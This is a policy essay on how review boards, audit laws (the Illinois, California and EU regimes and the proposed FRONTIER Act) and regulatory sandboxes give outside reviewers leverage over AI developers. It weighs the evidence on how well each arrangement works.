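A board that can only advise has one strong threat, which is to resign in public. The company would then lose the members' endorsement and have to explain why respected people no longer want to be associated with it, but the members would also lose their influence.

As a review board becomes more influential, its members have less reason to resign over any one decision. Suppose they expect to prevent 10 units of harm by staying, and think that resigning would have a 50% chance of stopping a particular bad decision. If they care only about preventing harm, they should resign only if that decision would cause more than 20 units. The company can overrule them on any less harmful decision without losing its board. If the board gains influence and members expect to prevent 30 units by staying, the threshold rises to 60.

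Real members also care about their principles and reputations, and the company can't be sure what would make them leave. But the example fits what happened at Axon. Members stayed when the company rejected their advice because they could still hope to influence the next decision. When Axon announced the drones without consulting them, they had much less hope of that, and so less to lose by leaving.

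Members can resign individually, as Acquisti did at Google, but they can all resign together only once. The company can then appoint a new board with fewer rights.

A board with the right to publish can use the threat of public criticism repeatedly. DeepMind Health's reviewers could criticise the company every year and keep their seats. A frontier developer could not let a board publish everything it saw, but it could let the board disclose that the company had rejected its advice, and on what subject, without revealing how a model works. The board could then object publicly to a moderately bad decision without resigning.

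None of this would let a board stop a company willing to accept the embarrassment. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is valuable but that "law needs to be a backstop". Huppert agrees that stronger laws are needed, but values voluntary oversight because laws set only a minimum.

### The case for quiet influence

Defenders of advisory boards can argue that public confrontations are a poor measure of a board's work. A design is easier to change before engineers have built it and salespeople have promised it to customers. A company may also be more willing to show early plans to people who won't immediately publicise them. If so, a good board would look idle to outsiders because they would never hear about many of the bad decisions it prevented.

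Axon's board offers some evidence for this. The members who credited themselves with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products were resigning in protest, so they had no reason to flatter the company. But they had an incentive to believe that their four years on the board had been worthwhile, and Axon might have made the same decision without them.

Better evidence would start with dated records of what the company planned before consulting the board, what the board advised and what the company then did. The records would have to include rejected advice, since a company that usually ignored its board could still list some successes. Someone other than the company should keep a copy, given what apparently happened to the reports on Axon's website.

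DeepMind Health's panel came closest to keeping such a record. Its 2018 report reviews the previous year's recommendations and prints the company's responses. DeepMind had fixed or planned to fix the security weaknesses, published two new hospital contracts and greatly expanded its work with patients. The panel still thought it had not explained its relationship with Google clearly enough. This is good evidence that the company responded to criticism, but journalists and the data protection regulator were also pressing it, so the changes can't be attributed to the panel alone.

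To help separate the board's influence from other factors, a company with more projects than its board can review could choose at random which ones to send. Outside assessors who do not know which projects the board reviewed could then judge how much each project changed between the first plan and the launch. With only a few projects a year at each company, several companies would probably have to take part to produce meaningful results.

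## Review under laws and government agreements

A developer can't repeal a law the way it can close a board it created. Laws can therefore settle terms that a developer and a reviewer would otherwise negotiate, such as whether there is a review, who conducts it, what the reviewer can see, who learns the findings and what happens after a bad result. The main American and European regimes settle some of these terms but usually let the developer choose its reviewer.

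| Regime | Must a review happen? | Who conducts it? | What does the reviewer examine? | Who learns the result, and what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Promised, but not a legal duty | An independent auditor or evaluator the company hires | Whether internal controls work | A board committee gets the reports and oversees repairs |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | A competent auditor, financially independent of the developer | Compliance with the law | Violations can bring penalties |
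| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | SB 813 requires none | Anyone on a state register, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A court can take the audit into account |
| Connecticut pilot (passed May 2026) | No | One of up to five approved bodies | An AI system's risks, against state standards | Verification can help the company in court |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed July 2026) | Yes, every year, and also every six months for the largest developers | An auditor the developer retains, and a licensed verifier for the largest | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and for the largest, whether its precautions are adequate | The government gets the verifier's report and can revoke its licence |
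| EU Code of Practice (published July 2025) | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Qualified evaluators the developer appoints | The model's systemic risks, with "adequate" access | The AI Office gets the results and can fine the developer |

### Whether a review has to happen

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks them, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.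 An independent committee of the company's board then receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the controls in place, so a company may choose its auditor before deciding what the auditor will check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signed contract would apparently be enough to meet the year-end deadline, and Anthropic, which engaged Accenture in September, may have met it already.

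Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that backed out would break a public promise to the president, which might deter it for now. The Accord leaves room for stronger measures, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

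On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)), so a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but few sales could be exempt from most of them.

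California's governor signed an amended version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Weil writes that the bill failed, and describes a version with a provision that the signed law lacks, which would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

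Connecticut's pilot, in which the state can approve up to five verifiers, is also voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to take part.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create a national audit requirement for AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in October. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

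The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That might be a mistake, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train capable models. A company could eventually build a model as dangerous as today's best ones without spending enough for the law to cover it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them meet their duties under the Act, also promise outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show the European AI Office in some other way that they comply.

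### Who is allowed to review

The Accord asks for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. As Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*, two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by an auditor who also has a stake in the outcome, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

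California has started to fill this gap for its own purposes. Under SB 813, the state must consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the verifier at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the law sets no limit on how much of a verifier's income can come from one client. The state must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that take account of conflicts of interest, misleading applications and poor cybersecurity. The working groups that help develop the criteria must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology but will be helping to decide who can check their employers.

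AB 1405, the companion law, restricts who can work as an auditor. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit the controls needed to comply with state law. CIO Dive adds that the register will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Illinois requires an audit, but Kalkar and colleagues find no public body there responsible for approving auditors. SB 813 does not guarantee any customers for the auditors that California will approve. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor from California's register, though nothing suggests that it would have to.

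The FRONTIER Act would combine a duty with a licence. To get the licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole and submit its methods and its staff's qualifications for approval. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

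This rule would discourage verifiers from being lenient, even if the developer chose and paid them. It would also encourage them to recommend every precaution they could think of, since they could lose their licence for omitting a warning but not for giving one that the developer ignored. Developers might then struggle to tell which warnings mattered. The rule would work best if regulators regularly checked verifiers' work, because otherwise a bad assessment might be discovered only after a disaster.

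### Access and publication

The EU code has the clearest terms on access. Signatories promise to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. They also promise not to store or analyse a test's questions and answers without the evaluator's permission, which addresses the worry that a developer could learn the test by observing it. The wording is vague, but an evaluator who is given only two days and a public interface can at least complain that the developer has broken a written commitment.

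Under the code, the developer sends the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Most findings under the American arrangements also go to a limited audience. Under the Accord, auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would send their reports to the Commerce Department through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could request them. Developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, but these describe a company's plans and contain little information on how well it carried them out.

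SB 813 requires each designated verifier to report annually to the state on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. If the verifier removes sensitive material, it must describe and justify the redaction in any published version and keep the original for five years. These reports could help people judge the verifier, but they don't have to include what it found at any particular company.

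The federal government has been even less open about its own reviews. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping specific test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the government shouldn't disclose the kinds of risk it looks for and what happens if it finds one.

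### What follows a bad result

Few of these regimes say that a model must stay off the market after a bad review. The European AI Office has the strongest powers. It can fine a company and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. An outside evaluator can't use these powers, and can only supply evidence and hope that the regulator acts.

A right to test models before release may also be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's testing institute. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore fail to test some models before release. A developer could make this more likely by submitting several models at once. It could also answer CAISI's questions slowly, unless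 the review period paused while CAISI waited.

In California, the consequences would come mainly through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 would make "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but not conclusive. This wording is a little odd because it also covers audits that went badly. A developer might cite the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person's lawyers would then want to see what the auditor found. A company that expected a damaging report could avoid this by not commissioning an audit.

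Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to make a much harder judgement about whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps people make a weapon, but they have no special expertise in how much medical progress would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death. It also seems strange for a private firm to settle that question.

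Developers would like a high threshold for government action. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it would leave a reviewer with little support when it found a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency.

### Duties that leave the company to decide

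A law can require companies to have audits but leave each company to decide whether the law applies to it. The best evidence comes from New York City, which began enforcing a law on hiring algorithms in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, and must post a summary of the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to job applicants. At most 5% of the employers had visibly done what the law required.

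The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than their own impressions, and post nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish this employer from one that doesn't use such a tool or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

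The audits that did appear may also be unrepresentative. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb treats ratios below that as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools might have been fair, but employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool, concluded that the law didn't cover it, or chosen not to post the audit.

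Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An easy improvement would be to make companies file a short explanation when they decide that a law doesn't cover them. Regulators could then check a sample of these explanations instead of guessing why a company had posted nothing.

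AI safety laws are less exposed to this problem, because a developer's revenue is easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. But the EU code has exceptions that depend partly on the developer's judgement. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluation if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge either decision, though possibly only after the model is in use.

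Developers can also influence the standard that their auditors apply. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Regulations would set minimum contents for the framework, but the developer would choose its own risk thresholds and could revise them, as long as it published a reason for any major change within 30 days. A developer that promised to test "where appropriate" would find the audit easier to pass than one that promised ten specific tests. Illinois took many of its duties from earlier laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those earlier laws also rely on frameworks that developers write.

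### What happened when Europe required platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act, a more encouraging precedent, requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. It must also publish the report, minus confidential details, and either follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why not.

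The first reports appeared in late 2024, and many of them found that platforms had failed to meet particular duties. Auditors can evidently report failures by the company that pays them, at least when the law requires publication and lists duties that they can check one by one. The audits are less convincing on vaguer duties, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or public health. The platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an auditor without better ones may rely on them.

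It is also unclear how much the audits have changed platforms' behaviour. The first fine under the act, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, came from a European Commission investigation that began two years earlier, before any of the audits were published. The fine shows that a regulator with its own investigative powers does not need to wait for an audit, though regulators might use later audits to choose what to investigate.

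### The dispute over mandates

Mandates strengthen reviewers' bargaining power, but how much depends on the penalty for going without a review. If the fine is small and the company can still release its model, it can realistically refuse. Developers could also still shop around for a lenient reviewer, so many supporters of mandates want to change who chooses and pays the reviewer.

Critics worry first that a weak standard will become permanent. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, warn that it could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. Once a company has paid for the audit the law requires, it has less reason to invite a harder one, and it can tell customers that it has passed. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act try to prevent this by requiring regular updates. The federal bill would also revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This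 is sensible in principle, but an agency would need considerable expertise to recognise that the methods were obsolete.

Another objection is that mandates favour large audit firms. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) argue in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors' standardised methods could crowd out more ambitious research on algorithms. The largest accounting firms did conduct most of the first platform audits in Europe. They have long experience with confidential records, which many small evaluators lack. But a firm that is good at checking whether a company followed its procedures may be poor at detecting a model's hidden dangerous skills. A law could require both kinds of expertise and allow different firms to supply them.

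Desai, again as an interested party, also argues that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers and that requirements should match the risks. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act largely avoid this problem by exempting small companies. BSA, the software trade group, opposed both California laws because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the two laws but asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Its support is not necessarily a concession, since a developer that expects regulation anyway may well prefer one set of rules to several.

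The most difficult objection is that the law may require answers that reviewers don't yet know how to give. Two developers could pass the same assessment, one because it was safe and the other because its reviewer's tests were inadequate. There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the supply to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but a rushed mandate could lower quality because companies facing a deadline would hire whoever was available.

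The immaturity of audit methods is a better argument against requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe than against compliance audits like the one in Illinois, which auditors have until 2028 to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the findings than the last. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A law could require the first level now and a higher one as methods improve, though developers would have an incentive to argue that the methods were not ready.

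## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox offers a developer something it wants, such as legal protection, if it lets a regulator supervise a test, whereas laws that require audits mostly work by threatening developers with penalties. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a supervised space where companies can try out an innovative product in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) popularized the idea by opening a sandbox for financial firms in 2016, and several governments have since created versions for AI.

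### What each side gives

In a sandbox, the developer shows the regulator its product and test results, and accepts conditions such as a limit on the number of users. The regulator explains how the law applies to the product. It may also promise not to fine the company for certain mistakes, or relax a rule for the length of the test. The explanation can be valuable even without relief from fines or rules, since investors may avoid a start-up that can't tell them whether its product is legal. The regulator gets to see a new technology early enough to write better rules for it.

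Engineers also use the word "sandbox" for an isolated computer system in which a model can run without affecting anything outside it. A regulatory sandbox instead changes a company's legal position, and it may involve no technical isolation because the test may need real patients or borrowers.

In a sandbox, a regulator supervises one particular project for a limited time, and can also provide a waiver, legal protection and advice. A waiver on its own lets a company ignore a rule, and the regulator may never look at the product again. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its published conditions, usually without an application or supervision. Officials giving ordinary regulatory advice tell a company how they read the law, but don't watch a test.

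### The European Union's AI sandboxes

Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The EU postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also allows the European AI Office to open its own sandbox. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces the preamble that explains them.

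A company applies to a national authority, which must answer within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. According to the preamble, authorities should consider how novel the system is, what legal difficulties it raises, how much other companies could learn from the project and whether the public would benefit. They may also consider their own capacity. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's actual costs. Applicants can appeal a rejection.

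The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. A narrow plan can leave out important problems. For example, a plan for a hiring tool might include a test of whether the tool treats men and women equally but no test of how it treats people with disabilities.

The company develops or tests its system under the authority's supervision. If the test involves real-world use, the company and the authority must agree on safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Data protection authorities take part when the project uses personal data. Article 59 of the AI Act also lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest, in fields such as health and transport. They can do this only if anonymous or synthetic data would not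 work, and they must keep the personal data in a protected environment and delete it afterwards. A company that is short of good data might value this permission more than protection from fines.

If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the EU AI Act requires adequate mitigation. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The authority also keeps its ordinary powers to supervise the company and order corrections.

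At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company can show these documents to the bodies that later check whether its product complies with the Act, and those bodies must take them "positively into account". But leaving the sandbox does not give the company official approval to sell its product, or even a legal presumption that the product complies.

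The public can read an exit report only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree to publish it. Even the Commission and the board of national representatives that helps apply the Act need the company's agreement to see it. A developer whose product did badly can therefore keep the report private. National authorities must publish their annual reports or summaries of them. The full reports must cover incidents and lessons learned, but Article 57 does not expressly require them to name the company involved in an incident.

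Authorities cannot fine a sandbox participant for breaking the AI Act if it kept to the plan and conditions and followed the authorities' guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. Participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to others. If a hiring tool in a sandbox wrongly rejected an applicant, the company might avoid a fine but still have to compensate the applicant.

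### Utah's mitigation agreements

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and the state agencies responsible for particular rules can negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements" that relax those rules for a company. Each agreement specifies how the company may use its product, what safeguards it needs and what relief it gets, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty. Under the original law, an agreement lasted up to a year and the office could extend it once.

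In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system asks a patient about their health and can send a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor approving it. The agreement came with several conditions:

- the system can renew only listed drugs, about 190 at the start, and the list leaves out opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections;
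- doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug;
- the system passes uncertain cases to a doctor;
- the company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI system.

The review of 250 renewals is a sensible start, but it can't rule out rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous errors in 250 typical cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 1,200 dangerous errors in 100,000 renewals. The actual rate could be far lower, and human doctors make mistakes too. To find out whether the system is safer than doctors, the state would need to keep checking a sample of renewals and compare the results with ordinary practice.

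Doctronic needed Utah's permission much more than a company in a European sandbox needs protection from fines, because state law normally allows only licensed people to make decisions about prescriptions. This put Utah in a strong position to demand conditions. But a state can relax only its own rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration could still decide that such a system is a medical device that needs federal authorisation.

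### Other schemes

Other governments have made different bargains with companies:

- Texas lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences and approvals that state law would otherwise require.
- A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total.
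- Britain's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and officials work out how to test medical AI.
- Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for several years that offers guidance on privacy law but no exemptions from it.
- Singapore pairs organisations that use AI with specialist testing firms, and its scheme is more about testing than about legal relief.

The EU is also trying to make sandboxes more alike across all kinds of products. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation, which Divissenko sees as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which goes further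 than the AI Act's protection from fines.

### Do sandboxes give reviewers more power?

A sandbox gives a regulator bargaining power if the developer values the relief and the regulator is free to withhold it. That power improves oversight only if the regulator also gets information it could not otherwise get and can act on it. Doctronic's agreement probably meets all these conditions, but a sandbox for frontier models would meet few of them.

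#### Whether the relief is valuable

Relief is most valuable when a rule stops a company from selling its product. Protection from fines is worth less, especially if the fines are still some way off. Under the current timetable in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sandbox that opened on the August 2027 deadline would spend its first four months protecting hiring companies from fines for breaking rules that did not yet apply.

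Guidance may be more valuable during this period. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply with the high-risk rules. A company that has to design its product now would benefit from knowing how a regulator is likely to interpret the law. Guidance matters most to small companies, because large ones can buy good legal advice.

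Frontier developers have little reason to seek legal relief in the United States, where they can generally release a model without outside review, so regulators have few restrictions to trade away. In the earlier bargaining example, legal relief also gave the board less bargaining power than a ban on unreviewed releases, because the developer could walk away just as easily as before.

The EU imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but its sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. A frontier developer might bring a chatbot built on its own model to the AI Office's sandbox, if the office opens one, but smaller companies would have priority. A developer that releases a new model every few months may also not want to wait three months for an answer.

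Sandboxes work better alongside strict rules than in place of them. But a regulator that gets its influence by granting exceptions has a reason to keep a bad rule. If a test shows that a rule serves no purpose, the legislature should repeal it for everyone, even though the regulator would then have less to offer the next company.

#### Whether the regulator can withhold it

An authority in Europe can reject an application, but it must apply common criteria, and the company can appeal. Once a company is in the sandbox, its protection from fines depends on its conduct and good faith, so the authority can't remove it just because it dislikes a test result. This reduces the authority's leverage somewhat but makes companies more willing to report problems. That is probably a good trade, because a company that feared a fine for every failure would show the regulator as little as possible.

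Politics can make refusal difficult even where the law permits it. A government that opened its sandbox to attract AI companies would find it embarrassing to turn away a famous one. A company with offers from several governments can also threaten to go elsewhere. Utah was less vulnerable to such a threat because Doctronic could not use an agreement with another state to renew prescriptions in Utah.

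#### Whether the regulator learns anything new

A regulator can learn a lot from even a modest sandbox for a small company's unreleased product, since it might otherwise know nothing about the product. Frontier models are different because some regulators can already demand access to them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU gained this power on 2 August 2026. A sandbox could still help, since engineers who take part willingly may explain things officials would not have known to ask about.

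Companies decide which products to enter in a sandbox and are likely to choose ones they expect to do well. A developer could also assign its best engineers to the sandbox project and give its other products much less attention. The regulator would then learn how safe the company can make a system when it tries hard, but not how safe its systems usually are. It could learn more by choosing the product itself, or by comparing the sandbox results with complaints and incident reports filed after the product launches.

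#### Whether it can act on what it learns

If an authority finds a flaw that probably also affects other companies' similar products, it can make the participant deal with the flaw and use its ordinary powers against the other companies if it can identify them. But it can't publish the exit report without the participant's consent, and confidentiality rules may limit what else it discloses. It could describe the flaw in general terms in its annual report, but that might come out months later. For serious flaws, the plan could require a prompt warning to other developers that doesn't name the participant.

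Utah can stop the service by letting the agreement expire and going back to its usual rules. In a sandbox that offers only guidance, however, the regulator can do little except stop helping a company that ignores the guidance but breaks no law.

### What private reviewers gain

The regulator gets whatever leverage a sandbox creates, because it controls the regulatory relief. A developer's review board or an outside evaluator gains none unless the sandbox's rules give it a role, and it could lose influence if the developer cites the regulator's supervision as a reason not to hire anyone else.

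The preamble to the EU's rules encourages authorities to involve outsiders where appropriate, such as research laboratories, civil society groups and notified bodies (organisations that check whether products meet EU requirements). But involvement might mean no more than attending a meeting. An outside reviewer would have leverage if the sandbox plan made the company's protection depend on giving the reviewer access, and if the reviewer could take its findings straight to the authority. It would be better still if the authority chose the reviewer, since a developer could otherwise pick a lenient one and still get legal protection.

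Singapore has given private testers a more definite role. In a 2025 pilot, it matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The testers gained experience with real products, which few evaluators outside the frontier developers have. But they depended on the organisations' cooperation, and an organisation that refused to cooperate would not have lost any legal protection.

A notified body that helps in a European sandbox may later have to certify the same product. The preamble says this involvement must not compromise the body's tasks or its compliance with the Act. A body that advised a company on its tests might later be reluctant to find them inadequate. The simplest precaution would be to have a different body certify the product, though in specialised fields there may not be another.

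### Evidence from finance

The best studies of regulatory sandboxes come from Britain, and they mostly measure what happened to the firms. In its 2017 report on lessons learned, the Financial Conduct Authority counted 146 applications to the first two rounds of its sandbox. It accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them tested their products. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests.

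These figures don't show that the sandbox caused the firms' success, because the FCA tried to choose good ones. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 50 are strong and have a 60% chance of finding investors, and 50 are weak and have a 20% chance. If the regulator admits 28 strong firms and 6 weak ones, about 53% of those it admits would find investors, compared with 33% of those it rejects, even if the sandbox had no effect.

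*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tries to separate the effect of the FCA's sandbox from the effect of how firms were selected for it. It compares firms that entered early with firms that entered later, since both groups had passed the same selection, and also compares participants with similar firms that never took part. Entering the sandbox raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15% and its probability of raising capital by 50%. A later version of the study also found that participants were more likely to survive and to file patents.

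This is reasonably good evidence that the sandbox helped firms. The comparison of early and late entrants is stronger evidence than the FCA's own figures, although firms that were about to raise money might have applied sooner. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox worked partly by making investors less uncertain about the firms and partly by lowering the cost of dealing with regulation.

The results are much weaker evidence about oversight, because funding and survival could have improved just as much if the FCA had learned nothing and customers had been worse off. A firm might even attract more money because investors overestimated how carefully the regulator had checked it. The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska use the term "riskwashing" for how a sandbox can make risky financial products look safe.

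A regulator with more qualified applicants than places could produce better evidence by choosing among them at random. It could follow the accepted and rejected firms for several years and compare complaints, customer losses and broken rules, as well as funding. To see whether supervision made the difference, it could supervise some participants' tests and give the others only written guidance. A small sandbox might need to run for many years, or pool its results with those of other countries, to include enough firms for a useful comparison.

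### Evidence from AI sandboxes

AI sandboxes have so far produced case reports and guidance, but no comparable estimates of their effects. Spain chose 12 high-risk AI systems for a pilot in April 2025, before the EU's rules for such systems applied. That December, Spain's AI supervisory agency published 16 guides on complying with the AI Act, which drew on the pilot. Companies outside the pilot can also use the guides, but the guides can't show whether the participants' systems became safer.

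Norway's sandbox publishes a final report on each project, and some of these reports have been inconvenient for the participant. In one project, the country's welfare agency wanted to develop an algorithm to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The 2022 report found it doubtful that the law allowed the agency to use people's records for this development. This suggests that regulators can work closely with a participant and still reach an unwelcome conclusion. However, the agency is a public body and may have minded the publicity less than a company with investors would.

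Utah's AI office studied mental-health chatbots first. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies can do with users' data. The office's work apparently helped shape the law, which is the kind of learning sandbox supporters hope for. But legislators could have learned much of this from hearings and published research, so it is hard to tell how much the office's agreements with companies added.

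None of these projects tested whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, so regulators have almost no direct evidence of how a sandbox would handle such risks. The projects are a better guide to AI products with a defined use, where officials can count errors and identify the people affected.

### How a regulator can start working for the company

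Officials in a sandbox help a company comply and also judge whether it has complied. After a year of solving problems with the company, they may want its product to succeed. If the company followed bad advice from the officials and somebody got hurt, their authority would also have to criticise itself in any critical report it wrote.

The AI Act adds to this pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". The same article also requires adequate mitigation of significant risks. But when the evidence of a risk is unclear, an official with a duty to support innovation may give the company the benefit of the doubt.

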